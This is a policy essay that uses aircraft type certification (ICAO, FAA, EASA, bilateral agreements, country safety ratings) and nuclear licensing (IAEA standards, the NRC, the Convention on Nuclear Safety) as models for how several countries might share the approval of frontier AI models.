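# Aircraft Type Certificates and Nuclear Safety Standards as Models for Shared Approval of AI

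## What has to be approved, and the steps of an approval

A type certificate is an authority's approval of the design of an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. A nuclear licence is a national regulator's permission to build or operate one particular facility. Governments use both to decide in advance whether a hazardous machine is safe enough, and have long done so for machines that one country designs and another wants to use. In aviation, the authority of the country where a design originates certifies it once, and authorities elsewhere then approve the same design, relying heavily on that work. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, publishes standards, and each country's regulator decides for itself whether to license a reactor. Since 2023, some writers on AI policy have proposed copying one arrangement or the other.

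Suppose several states set up an international developer, a joint project that builds AI models and is not overseen by any single national regulator. It finishes a model and wants to offer it in forty countries. Somebody has to judge whether the model is safe enough. If an international body makes that judgment, can one of the forty governments still refuse the model? If each government judges alone, does each of the forty regulators have to repeat the same tests?

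The approval would cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Usually the developer keeps this file on servers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, so users in Nairobi and Oslo can start using a new model on the same morning. Some developers publish the weights instead, and then anybody with enough hardware can run a copy, even if the developer later regrets the release. An airliner has to be built, delivered and entered on a national register, and a reactor takes years to build at a known site, so the receiving country has a natural opportunity to check them. With a model, a country has that opportunity only if somebody creates it, for instance by making the developer withhold service there until the country's regulator agrees.

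### Six tasks

Approval involves at least six tasks: writing the standard, gathering evidence, deciding whether the evidence shows compliance, permitting use, watching for defects after release, and withdrawing permission. One body can do all six, or several can divide them. The IAEA's 2018 guide *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* divides a nuclear regulator's work similarly, into regulations, authorization, review, inspection and enforcement. It adds emergency preparedness and communication with the public, which accompany an approval more than they form part of it.

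Writing the standard means deciding what counts as safe enough. In aviation, the authority does part of this after an applicant has come forward, with a particular design in mind. Each design has a certification basis, the exact set of rules, special conditions and exemptions against which the authority judges it. The fullest description of how this works across borders is *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the working manual that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) use with each other. Under it, an authority prescribes a special condition when a design has novel or unusual features that existing standards do not adequately address.

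The applicant gathers most of the evidence. Under the United States Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44704*, the head of the FAA must carry out whatever tests safety requires, or make the applicant carry them out, and an applicant who submits design data must certify that the data demonstrate compliance. Nuclear regulators work in much the same way. An applicant to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) submits a safety analysis report, which describes the reactor and the site and analyzes hypothetical accidents. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the agency bases its safety review of a standard design primarily on what the applicant submits.

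A finding of compliance is an authority's decision that the evidence shows a design or facility meets a stated requirement. The authority can reach it by reading documents, inspecting hardware, or watching or running a test. The applicant's own assertion of compliance is evidence for the finding but does not replace it. Making findings is the expensive step because it takes specialists, and it is the step for which regulators are most tempted to rely on each other's work.

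Finding that a product meets a technical standard is separate from deciding whether to permit its use. The FAA, for example, can approve a piece of cockpit equipment against its technical standard without approving its installation in any aircraft. The NRC weighs the environmental effects of a proposed plant as well as its safety. A government may have reasons to refuse a product even when the engineers' findings are right.

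Watching for defects begins once the product is in use. FAA and EASA give the main part of this work to the authority of the state of design, the country responsible for the organisation that designed the aircraft. That authority tracks reports of malfunctions and accidents, investigates suspected unsafe conditions and tells the other authority what it finds. The importing authority must also report dangerous-looking failures on aircraft in its own register. In nuclear regulation, the IAEA requires the regulator to review a facility before authorizing it and again over its lifetime.

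Regulators can take several weaker measures before withdrawing permission. An aviation authority that discovers an unsafe condition normally issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or limit the aircraft. It can also amend or revoke the certificate. Nuclear regulators may likewise amend, suspend or revoke an authorization, according to the IAEA's description of their functions. How easily they can do so depends on what they promised earlier. Once the NRC has certified a standard reactor design, it can modify that design only if the design failed to meet the rules in force when it was certified, or if adequate protection of the public requires the change. Companies want this stability before they spend money on a plant, but it leaves later regulators less freedom to change the decision.

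### Design, item, operator and site

The six tasks can apply to four objects: a design, an individual item, an operator or a site. Approving a design means judging its drawings and specifications, and the approval covers every copy that matches them. Approving an individual item means checking whether one physical copy matches the approved design and is in a fit state. For an operator, the regulator examines the organisation, including its staff and procedures. For a site, it examines the ground, the weather, the people who live nearby and the prospects of protecting them in an emergency.

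When an airline buys a new airliner in the United States, the FAA has already issued a type certificate for the design and a production certificate that lets the manufacturer build copies. The owner must still apply for an airworthiness certificate for that particular aircraft, which the FAA issues when it finds that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. A manufacturer that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each one. The airline also needs its own approval, air carrier certification, which the FAA's *Licenses & Certificates* page lists separately from the certificates for aircraft. According to the US National Academies, the FAA service that approves designs, factories and individual aircraft is not responsible for overseeing pilots or airlines.

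A nuclear plant needs an approved site as well as an approved design, and the NRC can approve the two separately. It can certify a standard reactor design without reference to any location. It can also grant an early site permit, which resolves questions about earthquakes, population and emergency planning before anyone has chosen a reactor. To build a plant, a company then applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and, on conditions, operation. The application can cite the certified design and the site permit, and the NRC does not reopen the issues it resolved in those proceedings. Before the company may run the plant, the NRC verifies that the finished plant has passed the inspections and tests specified in the licence. Newer US reactor rules, in the eCFR's *Subpart H—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, also separate design certifications, site permits and licences.

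Nuclear licensing links approval of the plant and its operator more closely than aviation does. The NRC examines the applicant's technical qualifications as part of licensing the plant, and the IAEA (2026), in a draft guide on licensing, defines an authorization as written permission for a person or organisation to conduct specified activities. A reactor licence thus names who may run that particular reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty that the IAEA quotes in its training material, assigns prime responsibility for the installation's safety to the licence holder.

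AI models fit these categories only loosely. The trained weights are the nearest thing to a design. They can be copied exactly, so checking a copy against the approved file is trivial compared with inspecting an airframe. But the product people use also includes the instructions, tools and filters that a company puts around the model, and two companies running the same weights may choose these very differently. Further training also changes the weights themselves. Approving a model would therefore not settle who runs it or how, much as a type certificate does not settle whether the airline is competent. The counterpart of a site would be the data centre, where the concern is probably theft of the weights more than harm to the neighbourhood.

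### Who performs each task

In the table, the certificating authority is the first to certify an aircraft design, and is normally the authority of the state of design. The validating authority is the authority of an importing country or region whose approval the design also needs.

| Task | Aviation | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | National and regional authorities write the detailed rules; international standards set a minimum | The IAEA publishes standards; each state decides what to adopt and writes its own binding rules |
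| Gathering evidence | The manufacturer, with tests that the certificating authority requires or runs | The applicant or operator, with inspections by the national regulator |
| Making the finding of compliance | The certificating authority; the validating authority relies on its work and may examine selected points | The national regulator |
| Permitting use | The country of registration, for each aircraft; the airline's national authority, for the operator | The national regulator, for each plant and its operator |
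| Watching for defects | Chiefly the authority of the state of design, with reports from countries of registration | The operator and the national regulator |
| Withdrawing permission | The certificating authority, for its own type certificate; each country, for aircraft on its register | The national regulator |

The main difference is in the third row. Aviation authorities share their findings, while nuclear regulators share standards but mostly make their own findings, each for the plants on its own territory. The international layer is limited in both fields. In aviation it consists mainly of the Chicago Convention of 1944 and the standards under it, which set duties for states but leave national authorities to issue certificates. The IAEA issues no reactor licences, and its safety guides open with the statement that "Regulating safety is a national responsibility".

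A single country can refuse approval under either arrangement. A national nuclear regulator can withhold the licence. Refusal is less common in aviation, because the importing country has normally agreed to give weight to the exporter's certificate, but it can still refuse. The FAA and EASA allow an importing authority to issue its own directive if it believes an aircraft is unsafe and the state of design disagrees. It must first consult its counterpart and consider the written reasons against acting.

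### Reliance, recognition and validation

Regulators can use each other's work in several ways, which differ in who makes the final decision. Medical regulation has the most careful definitions. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), which the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) wrote for national authorities, defines reliance as a regulator giving "significant weight" to another body's assessment in reaching its own decision. The relying regulator remains independent and accountable for the result. Singapore's health regulator, for example, accepts a shorter application for a medical device that a regulator on its approved list has already reviewed, but it can still ask for more information and makes the final decision on registration.

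Recognition goes further than reliance, because the regulator accepts the other body's decision itself, with little or no review. IMDRF cites mutual recognition between the Australian and British device regulators as an example, and says there should be evidence that the other authority's requirements are sufficient to meet one's own. Recognition therefore depends on agreement about standards, while reliance need not, since a regulator can rely on a foreign laboratory's test results but apply a stricter threshold to them. The World Health Organization's *Covid-19 vaccines* safety manual places these practices on a scale from fully independent decisions to mutual recognition.

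Of the six tasks, regulators most readily rely on work from abroad for evidence and findings, but they do much of the watching themselves. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) argues that reliance frees national regulators for work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as watching for harm after a product goes on sale and overseeing local distribution.

In aviation, validation is the procedure by which one authority approves a design that another has already certified, relying on the other's work. It ends in a second certificate, but how much the second authority relies on the first varies. The UK CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, describes the usual routes. For a complex design, it may carry out a technical investigation, generally limited to novel technology, points of safety significance and differences between the two countries' standards.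 For a simpler design, it issues its certificate without a technical investigation. Minor changes and repairs need no application or new certificate under a route called acceptance, which comes close to recognition.

Validation also lets an authority rely on another authority's finding while keeping its own standard. The certificating authority can examine the aircraft against the importing country's rules and state that it complies with them. This helps the FAA fulfil its duty under US law to find that a design meets American requirements before issuing a certificate. The FAA's *Bilateral Agreements* page describes its agreements with foreign authorities as an alternative means of making such findings, and adds that the FAA remains responsible for them.

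Acceptance gives the importing authority much less opportunity to question an approval. Under the transatlantic procedures, the authority audits a sample of accepted approvals every year rather than reviewing them in advance. The FAA and EASA have agreed that an audit should not call an existing approval into question unless it reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules.

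## 1944 to 2000: international aircraft standards, national certificates

The division of work between aviation authorities goes back to the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which governments signed in December 1944. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states.

### What the Chicago Convention settled

Four articles of the convention matter most here (the text is on PacLII, an online legal library). Article 31 requires every aircraft that flies internationally to have a certificate of airworthiness issued or "rendered valid" by its state of registry, the country where it is registered. A country renders a certificate valid by accepting another country's certificate as equivalent to its own. The certificate is for an individual aircraft, and neither Article 31 nor Article 33 mentions approval of the aircraft's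 design.

Under Article 33, the other member states must recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it meet or exceed the minimum standards set under the convention. A Dutch airliner can therefore land in Lagos without Nigerian engineers first reviewing its design.

In Article 37, member states promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable and assign ICAO to adopt standards and recommended practices on subjects including airworthiness. ICAO's Council, a permanent body of states elected by the full membership, adopts the standards and attaches them to the convention as annexes.

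Under Article 38, a state may depart from these standards if it finds one impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. It does not need anyone's approval, but it must notify ICAO at once, and the Council must then tell all the other states. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has sixty days to give notice or say what it intends to do.

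If an aircraft did not meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, Article 39 requires its certificate to list every way it fell short. Under Article 40, the aircraft may then enter another country only with that country's permission, and any country may refuse to import it. Article 41 exempts older designs, defined as types whose prototype was submitted to a national authority less than three years after ICAO adopted the standard.

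ICAO has few enforcement powers. Its Council must report breaches of the convention to member states, and to the Assembly if the state in breach fails to act within a reasonable time. ICAO's public information pages describe interpreting and implementing its standards as a sovereign responsibility of states. ICAO does not certify aircraft and cannot ground them. Lawyers who study the organisation often conclude that it has been better at writing safety standards than at getting every country to apply them.

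### Annex 8 and the duties of states

The airworthiness standards are in Annex 8. In the 1950s ICAO declared that these were the minimum standards Article 33 refers to, according to a history of the annex on GlobalSpec, a database of technical standards. ICAO accepted at the time that the annex might contain no technical standards for some classes of aircraft. The standards it does contain are broad and, according to the publisher's description of ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022), do not replace national airworthiness codes, which contain the detail needed to certify an aircraft. Each country may write its own code or adopt another country's.

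In June 2011, for example, the Council adopted an amendment requiring new designs to use fire extinguishers without halon, a gas that damages the ozone layer, in engines, auxiliary power units and lavatories. The rule became applicable at the end of 2014, according to the list of amendments in ICAO's *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2010), an earlier edition of the annex with later replacement pages. National authorities then had to put the rule into their own codes and check designs against it.

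Under Annex 8, the state of design and the state of registry have separate duties. According to ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual*, which explains how to apply the annex, the state of design ensures that the design requirements meet the annex and issues the type certificate once it has satisfactory evidence of compliance. ICAO formally required type certificates only for applications made from March 2004 onwards, though national authorities had already issued them for decades.

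Annex 8 is also the basis for the two states' exchange of defect reports. When a country first registers an aircraft of a given type, it tells the state of design. From then on, the state of design must send that country any mandatory safety information about the type and tell it if the type certificate is suspended or revoked.

All this assumes that some state has jurisdiction over the designer. Where companies from several countries build an aircraft together, ICAO's manual still expects one applicant to take overall responsibility for the design. For registration, the 2010 edition provides for an organisation without a single home country. If an international agency operates aircraft that are on no national register, the agency's member states are jointly and severally bound by the duties of a state of registry, so each can be held to all of them. The definition of the state of design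 has no such provision. Applied to an international AI developer that no single state oversees, the aviation rules would therefore leave it unclear who had to approve its model first and who had to send out corrections later.

### Why importing authorities still examined designs

Article 33 did not make type certificates valid worldwide, chiefly because it covers aircraft that visit one country while registered in another. When a Brazilian airline buys a French aircraft and registers it at home, Brazil becomes the state of registry. It must then issue a certificate of airworthiness, or validate an existing one, based on satisfactory evidence that the aircraft meets Brazil's own design requirements. Recognition of France's certificate abroad does not establish that the aircraft meets those requirements.

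Annex 8 sets only broad minimum standards, so two national codes can both exceed them and still differ on a particular structural load or warning system. A design that satisfies one code may therefore fail the other. The FAA's *Type Validation and Post-Type Validation Procedures* (2005) notes that a country is responsible for the safety of every aircraft on its register, including imported ones, and that its engineers need to know a design well enough to deal with later faults.

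Each country decides how much to examine. ICAO encourages importing authorities to give the greatest possible credit to work already done and to avoid repeating tests. A country that has adopted the same airworthiness code as the state of design can validate the type certificate without a technical investigation if it is satisfied with the other authority's process and findings. Many countries have no aircraft industry and no engineers who could review a design. ICAO advises them to accept foreign type certificates directly or to hire qualified people temporarily.

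Some countries with more expertise have also chosen direct acceptance. In 2005, according to the FAA, Australia did not issue its own type certificates for designs that American or European authorities had certified. Its officials studied these designs only so that they could oversee the aircraft once they were on the Australian register. The United States needed a more formal arrangement because its law makes the FAA responsible for finding that a design complies.

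### The early bilateral agreements

That arrangement was the bilateral airworthiness agreement, which two governments concluded by exchanging diplomatic notes. By August 1982 the United States had 24 of them (FAA, *Bilateral Airworthiness Agreements*, 1982). Most were with Western countries, but some were with Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, which were then in the Soviet bloc. The FAA regarded them as technical agreements, not trade agreements. They were meant to spare manufacturers from repeating the same tests and analysis for every importing country.

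An American manufacturer did not need a bilateral airworthiness agreement to sell abroad, and the United States did not encourage other countries to seek one unless they had an aircraft industry that wanted to export to it. When a government asked for an agreement, other US departments, including State, Defense and Commerce, first reviewed the request. The FAA then evaluated the foreign authority's technical competence and legal powers, the country's airworthiness laws, the general standard of its industry, and whether the country needed an agreement. Officials from the two sides drafted a text only after a favourable assessment, and they could limit it to certain products.

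The wording differed slightly from country to country, but the substance was the same. The importing state promised to give the exporting authority's certification the same validity as its own authority's. The exporting authority had to certify compliance with the requirements that the importing state had notified it of.

The importing state could also add requirements if it found them necessary to reach the level of safety its own rules required of a similar domestic product. The agreement between the United States and Australia, in force from June 1975, named special conditions among these requirements. The importing authority had to tell its counterpart promptly of any additions. Each authority also had to keep the other informed of its laws and of all modifications and special inspections it made mandatory for products covered by the agreement.

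When authorities interpreted a rule differently, the authority that issued the rule decided what it meant. If Australian engineers certified an aircraft against an American requirement, for example, the FAA's interpretation prevailed. This let the FAA accept foreign findings without giving up control of the standard. Foreign authorities had to learn how the FAA interpreted its rules, since a finding based on a misreading would have little value.

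Either government could end the agreement for any reason on sixty days' written notice. The FAA gave loss of confidence in the other authority's competence as an example. Ending the agreement would end acceptance of every product under it, including designs nobody doubted, so the power to add requirements was more useful in a disagreement over a single aircraft.

### The US rule for imported designs

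The agreements take effect in American law through section 21.29 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which allows the FAA to issue a type certificate for an imported product only if the country of manufacture has an agreement with the United States. The foreign authority must also certify that it has examined and tested the product and found that it meets either the applicable FAA requirements or the authority's own requirements plus whatever the FAA adds to reach an equivalent level of safety.

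The foreign certification counts as competent evidence for the FAA's own finding, and the resulting certificate has the same legal meaning as one for an American design. According to the 1982 circular, the FAA could credibly make such findings because it had evaluated the foreign authority beforehand, stayed in contact with it, and familiarised itself with each product.

That evaluation also limits what the FAA should do later. Under the agency's 2005 order, staff should start by assuming they can leave every compliance decision to the certificating authority, and should justify any they keep. They should not use validation to audit that authority's competence, though the FAA may do more if the authority has not certified that kind of product before. This is a sensible way to save work, but it relies heavily on the FAA's evaluation of the foreign authority, which can go out of date.

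The United States concluded its last bilateral airworthiness agreements before 1996 and has since used bilateral aviation safety agreements, which the FAA says can also cover maintenance, flight operations and environmental certification. A general agreement between governments sets the framework, and a separate document, the implementation procedures for airworthiness, specifies which products qualify and how the authorities handle each approval. These procedures can also cover supplemental type certificates, which approve major modifications to an existing design. The FAA could not accept these certificates from abroad under the older agreements.

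The general agreement has little effect without implementation procedures. In *International Cooperation*, the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), an American trade body, complains that the United States has signed dozens of agreements but that only a few contain such procedures. The association says the others mainly provide a chance for handshake photographs. The procedures that the FAA and EASA now use with each other grew out of this type of general agreement.

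### The FAA's assessments of whole countries

A bilateral agreement concerns an authority that certifies products. Many more countries have no aircraft industry but have airlines that fly abroad, which their authorities must supervise. In August 1992 the FAA began its International Aviation Safety Assessment, in which it judges whether a country oversees its airlines according to ICAO standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA assesses the country's ability to meet the standards, not individual airlines' ability. The assessment covers eight "critical elements" defined by ICAO, including aviation law, qualified technical staff, licensing, continuing surveillance and the resolution of safety concerns.

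The FAA set out its current procedure in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). It assesses a country without a rating when one of that country's airlines applies to fly to the United States, or to operate flights that an American airline sells under its own code. For countries with a good rating, the FAA reviews the risks at least once a year, using ICAO audit findings, inspections of parked aircraft, complaints and the time since the last assessment. If the FAA has concerns, it may first raise them informally.

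Before a formal assessment, the FAA asks the foreign authority to complete a checklist. Afterwards, the FAA gives the authority a list of findings, and the authority can then show what it has corrected. At a final meeting, the two sides mark each finding as open or closed and sign a record, and the FAA then assigns the rating. A country that fails gets a plan of corrections and can ask for a new assessment later.

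The FAA began publishing ratings of countries in 1994, using three categories, and merged the lower two in 2000. Category 1 now means that a country meets ICAO standards for safety oversight, and Category 2 means that it does not. One serious deficiency, such as a lack of trained inspectors, is enough for a Category 2 rating. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance but may not expand or change them. Airlines with no such flights may not start any. Both can avoid these restrictions by leasing an aircraft with its crew from an authorised airline supervised by the United States or a Category 1 country.

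Since 2022, an assessment has also been able to affect product approvals. When the FAA notifies a country of a safety concern serious enough for a reassessment, it holds that country's flights to the United States at current levels and stops accepting approvals that the country's authority issues under a bilateral safety agreement. One stated reason for this policy was to free the process from outside pressure to delay. The policy gives the foreign authority a strong motive to respond quickly, although an authority that supervises airlines poorly may still certify aircraft competently.

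Most rated countries are in Category 1. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list of ratings from April 2025, put Bangladesh in Category 2, along with six Caribbean states that share a rating because they share one aviation authority, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. Kazakhstan completed an assessment in September 2026, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Completes Key Aviation Safety Review Ahead of Potential US Flights* (2026), and EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) described a review of India planned for mid-November.

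The FAA lowered Mexico's air safety rating to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023, according to LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026). During those 28 months, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones with their own aircraft, however safe each airline was. The FAA assessed Mexico again in August 2026 and found 21 gaps for the country to fix by December, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). Mexico stays in Category 1 until a final decision due in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). Specialists cited in the same newspaper's *México podría volver a Categoría 2 ante la FAA* (2026) expected a downgrade to reduce flight options and put upward pressure on fares.

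The penalty works because airlines want to fly to the United States. A small country could assess the FAA in the same way, but American airlines would lose little if that country closed its market to them. Some proposals for AI would have an international body make this kind of assessment, which they call jurisdictional certification.

### ICAO's audits

ICAO has audited its members since 1999 under the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. Its auditors put a standard set of questions to a country's aviation authority, covering the same eight critical elements, and check the evidence behind the answers. The result, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions that the country answered satisfactorily. The country then draws up a plan to correct the deficiencies. ICAO publishes audit results, but a low score does not in itself restrict flights.

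In its first round of audits, between March 1999 and July 2004, ICAO audited 181 states, almost all of its members, and found deficiencies in many of them, according to a secretariat study (ICAO, 2005). All of these states had promised to follow the convention's standards when they accepted it, but that promise was a poor indication of whether they could supervise an airline.

An audit can lead to restrictions when another government acts on it. The FAA's reasons for reassessing a country include negative ICAO findings and failure to carry out the resulting plans, though it considers audit information more than two years old to be of limited value. ICAO also suggests in its manual that an importing authority consider audit results when deciding how closely to examine a foreign design.

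### Do the audits improve oversight?

The FAA's first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities examined. By 2022, 90 per cent of the countries with a rating were in Category 1. In its Federal Register statement, the FAA calls this improvement "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness".

The two figures describe different groups of countries, which weakens the comparison. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from its list after four years, or two since 2022, with no flights to the United States, no shared flight codes and no significant contact with the FAA. A Category 2 country with no US flights cannot start any with its own aircraft, so it is especially likely to be removed. Removing such countries raises the share in Category 1 even if no authority improves. ICAO began its own audits during the same period, and governments may have improved their oversight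 for other reasons, such as the growth of their airlines.

A more convincing test would compare countries whose airlines depend on the American market with similar countries whose airlines do not, and would look at accidents as well as ratings. The FAA's before-and-after figures do not allow such a test. Mexico's return to Category 1 makes it plausible that a threat to an airline's routes can push a government to fix its regulator's faults. But the FAA found 21 more gaps there less than three years later, so a good rating needs regular checking.

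## 1957 to 2015: international nuclear safety standards, national licences

No nuclear treaty has an equivalent of Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, which obliges countries to recognise each other's aircraft certificates. A reactor stays on one country's territory, and that country's regulator licenses it. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they let it write safety standards for everyone but enforce them only in projects that it ran or assisted.

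### What the IAEA may require

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA Statute, the treaty that created the agency, authorises it to establish standards that protect health and reduce danger to life and property. Under the same clause, the agency must apply the standards to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment, services or information it has supplied. A state may also ask the agency to apply them to its other nuclear activities. Otherwise a state can adopt, adapt or ignore them.

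According to *International law and nuclear energy*, a 1995 overview by the IAEA officials ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, a state that receives technical assistance or help with a reactor from the IAEA must sign an agreement to follow the standards it lists. In these projects the agency has powers much like a regulator's, at least on paper. Under Article XII of its statute, it may examine a reactor's design and approve it only if it meets health and safety standards. It may send inspectors who have access at all times to places, data and staff. If the state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the agency may suspend its help and take back what it supplied.

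The founding governments expected the IAEA to become an important supplier of nuclear fuel. Most countries instead bought reactors and fuel directly from each other, so these powers have applied to few power plants.

The Statute also provides for inspectors who check whether the agency follows its own safety rules in its own operations. This is the nearest nuclear precedent for overseeing an international AI developer, but it is not reassuring, because the inspectors belong to the agency they inspect.

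### Safety is separate from safeguards

The IAEA is better known for safeguards, its inspections to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often mean this work. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

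Safeguards have a stronger legal basis than the safety standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear material, and the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a breach to the UN Security Council. No treaty gives the agency a comparable right to inspect reactors for safety.

IAEA safeguards inspectors count and measure nuclear material. They do not assess a plant's safety, such as whether its backup generators would survive a flood. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 were under IAEA safeguards at the time.

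### One requirement, from principle to national law

The IAEA began its standards programme in 1958 and at first mainly collected experience and good practice, according to its own history (IAEA, 2011). In 1978 it issued its first codes of practice for power reactors, covering government regulation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance. Today the standards have three levels.

The Safety Fundamentals (IAEA, 2006) are the top level of the standards and set out one safety objective and ten principles. The Safety Requirements come next and state what governments, regulators and operators "shall" do. Below these, the Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements, using the word "should". A user may replace a guide's recommended measure with an equivalent one, according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR.

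The demand for an independent regulator appears at all three levels. Under the second of the ten principles, a country's legal framework for safety must include an independent regulatory body. One of the Safety Requirements specifies that the government must ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from organisations that could unduly influence them.

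The corresponding guide, the IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, covers how to run such a body, including finance, legal assistance, research and arrangements for hiring outside experts. These details affect independence, because a regulator that gets all its technical advice from the industry will find it hard to contradict the industry.

None of this binds a company until a state puts it into national law. Japan created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, by law in 2012. The law requires the authority's chair and four commissioners to exercise their powers independently, and in principle it bars staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The IAEA had published the principle of regulatory independence six years earlier, but Japan passed the law only after the Fukushima accident.

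Britain uses the standards less directly. When ONR last revised its safety assessment principles, the criteria its inspectors use, it compared them with the IAEA's standards.

### Who writes a standard, and how long it takes

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the preparation of a safety standard into fourteen steps. Agency staff first write a proposal explaining why a new or revised standard is necessary. Committees of national experts review it, and so does the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the whole series. Staff and outside experts draft the text only after these reviews.

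The committees examine the draft, and governments normally have 120 days to comment on it. For example, *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, a notice from the trade body WNTI, lists 25 May 2025 as the deadline for states to comment on a draft guide to licensing nuclear installations. If comments from a state and an observer organisation conflict, agency staff give priority to the state's. The revised text then goes back to the committees and the commission. The agency's 35-state Board of Governors approves Fundamentals and Requirements, while its Director General issues Guides.

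The manual's minimum times for each step add up to between 31 and 44 months for a Safety Requirement, depending mainly on how long drafting takes. Guides take about three and a half months less because they skip the Board. An AI developer would probably release several generations of models in that time.

The agency originally chose committee members for their technical competence. It later invited every member state to nominate somebody, to encourage wider use of the standards, according to *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) by Tonhauser, then head of the IAEA's nuclear and treaty law section. The committees decide by consensus and work only in English, and members' governments or organisations pay their costs. Countries with few nuclear specialists can comment on drafts but therefore probably have much less influence in the committees.

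In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) calls for a faster and more flexible process, with less work for small revisions. It also says that staff should wait until knowledge of a new subject is mature enough before starting a guide to it, and publish less formal reports in the meantime. This rule is sensible for reactors, but it might always make a guide to a fast-changing technology seem premature.

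### What the national regulator decides

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty on civil nuclear power plants on land, requires each party to have a national licensing system that prohibits anyone from operating a plant without a licence. The plant's safety must be assessed before construction, before start-up and throughout its life, and the regulator must oversee a review of each assessment.

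The regulator approves the site, decides whether the design has several layers of protection so that one failure does not release radiation, and checks the finished plant. Once running, the plant must stay within operational limits, such as a maximum coolant temperature or a minimum number of working pumps.

There are practical reasons for giving the licence holder prime responsibility for safety. It employs the staff, controls the plant from hour to hour, and can shut the reactor down before the regulator has heard of a problem. If the regulator shared this responsibility, the licence holder could answer criticism by pointing out that the regulator had approved its decisions.

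The state is responsible for making the operator comply, because only the state can pass laws and punish those who break them. It would also have to organise an evacuation. The convention's preamble assigns responsibility for nuclear safety to the state with jurisdiction over the plant.

This assumes that such a state exists and has control. In April 2026 Ukraine told the other parties that it could meet its obligations only partially, because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government said that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant was preventing Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control.

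An international AI developer outside every national jurisdiction would raise a similar difficulty from the start. Regional organisations of states can join the convention, as Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) has, but its member states still license the reactors.

### Separating regulation from promotion

Under Article 8 of the convention, each state must effectively separate its regulator from any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The United States had made this change twenty years earlier. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, many critics thought that promoting nuclear power was weakening the commission's safety regulation. At public hearings that began in 1972, some experts from its own laboratories doubted that the commission had shown that emergency cooling systems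 would work.

Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. A new regulator, the NRC, took over licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and the weapons programme. The NRC opened in January 1975 with much of the old commission's regulatory staff and most of its rules. At first, the main difference was that the staff no longer answered to people whose job was to make nuclear power succeed.

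The IAEA still both promotes nuclear energy and sets safety standards. Its Statute gives it the aim of accelerating and enlarging the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and the task of writing safety standards. The conflict is milder than it was in the United States because the agency does not license reactors. It would be serious in an international AI body that both built and approved models.

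### Chernobyl and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

After the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979, governments agreed only on guidelines for reporting accidents and helping each other. In April 1986, the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union spread radioactive material across Europe. States then acted much faster, and by February 1987 two treaties were in force, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on providing assistance.

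A treaty on preventing accidents took longer. The IAEA's members asked for a draft in 1991, experts held seven meetings on it, and a conference adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It came into force in October 1996. Its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention" and says it commits states to safety principles rather than detailed standards.

One article comes close to requiring dangerous plants to close. Each state had to review its existing plants when it joined and, where necessary, urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If a state could not make a plant safe enough, it was to plan the plant's closure. But the state itself judges whether a plant is safe enough, and it may consider its energy supply and the economic effects when timing the closure.

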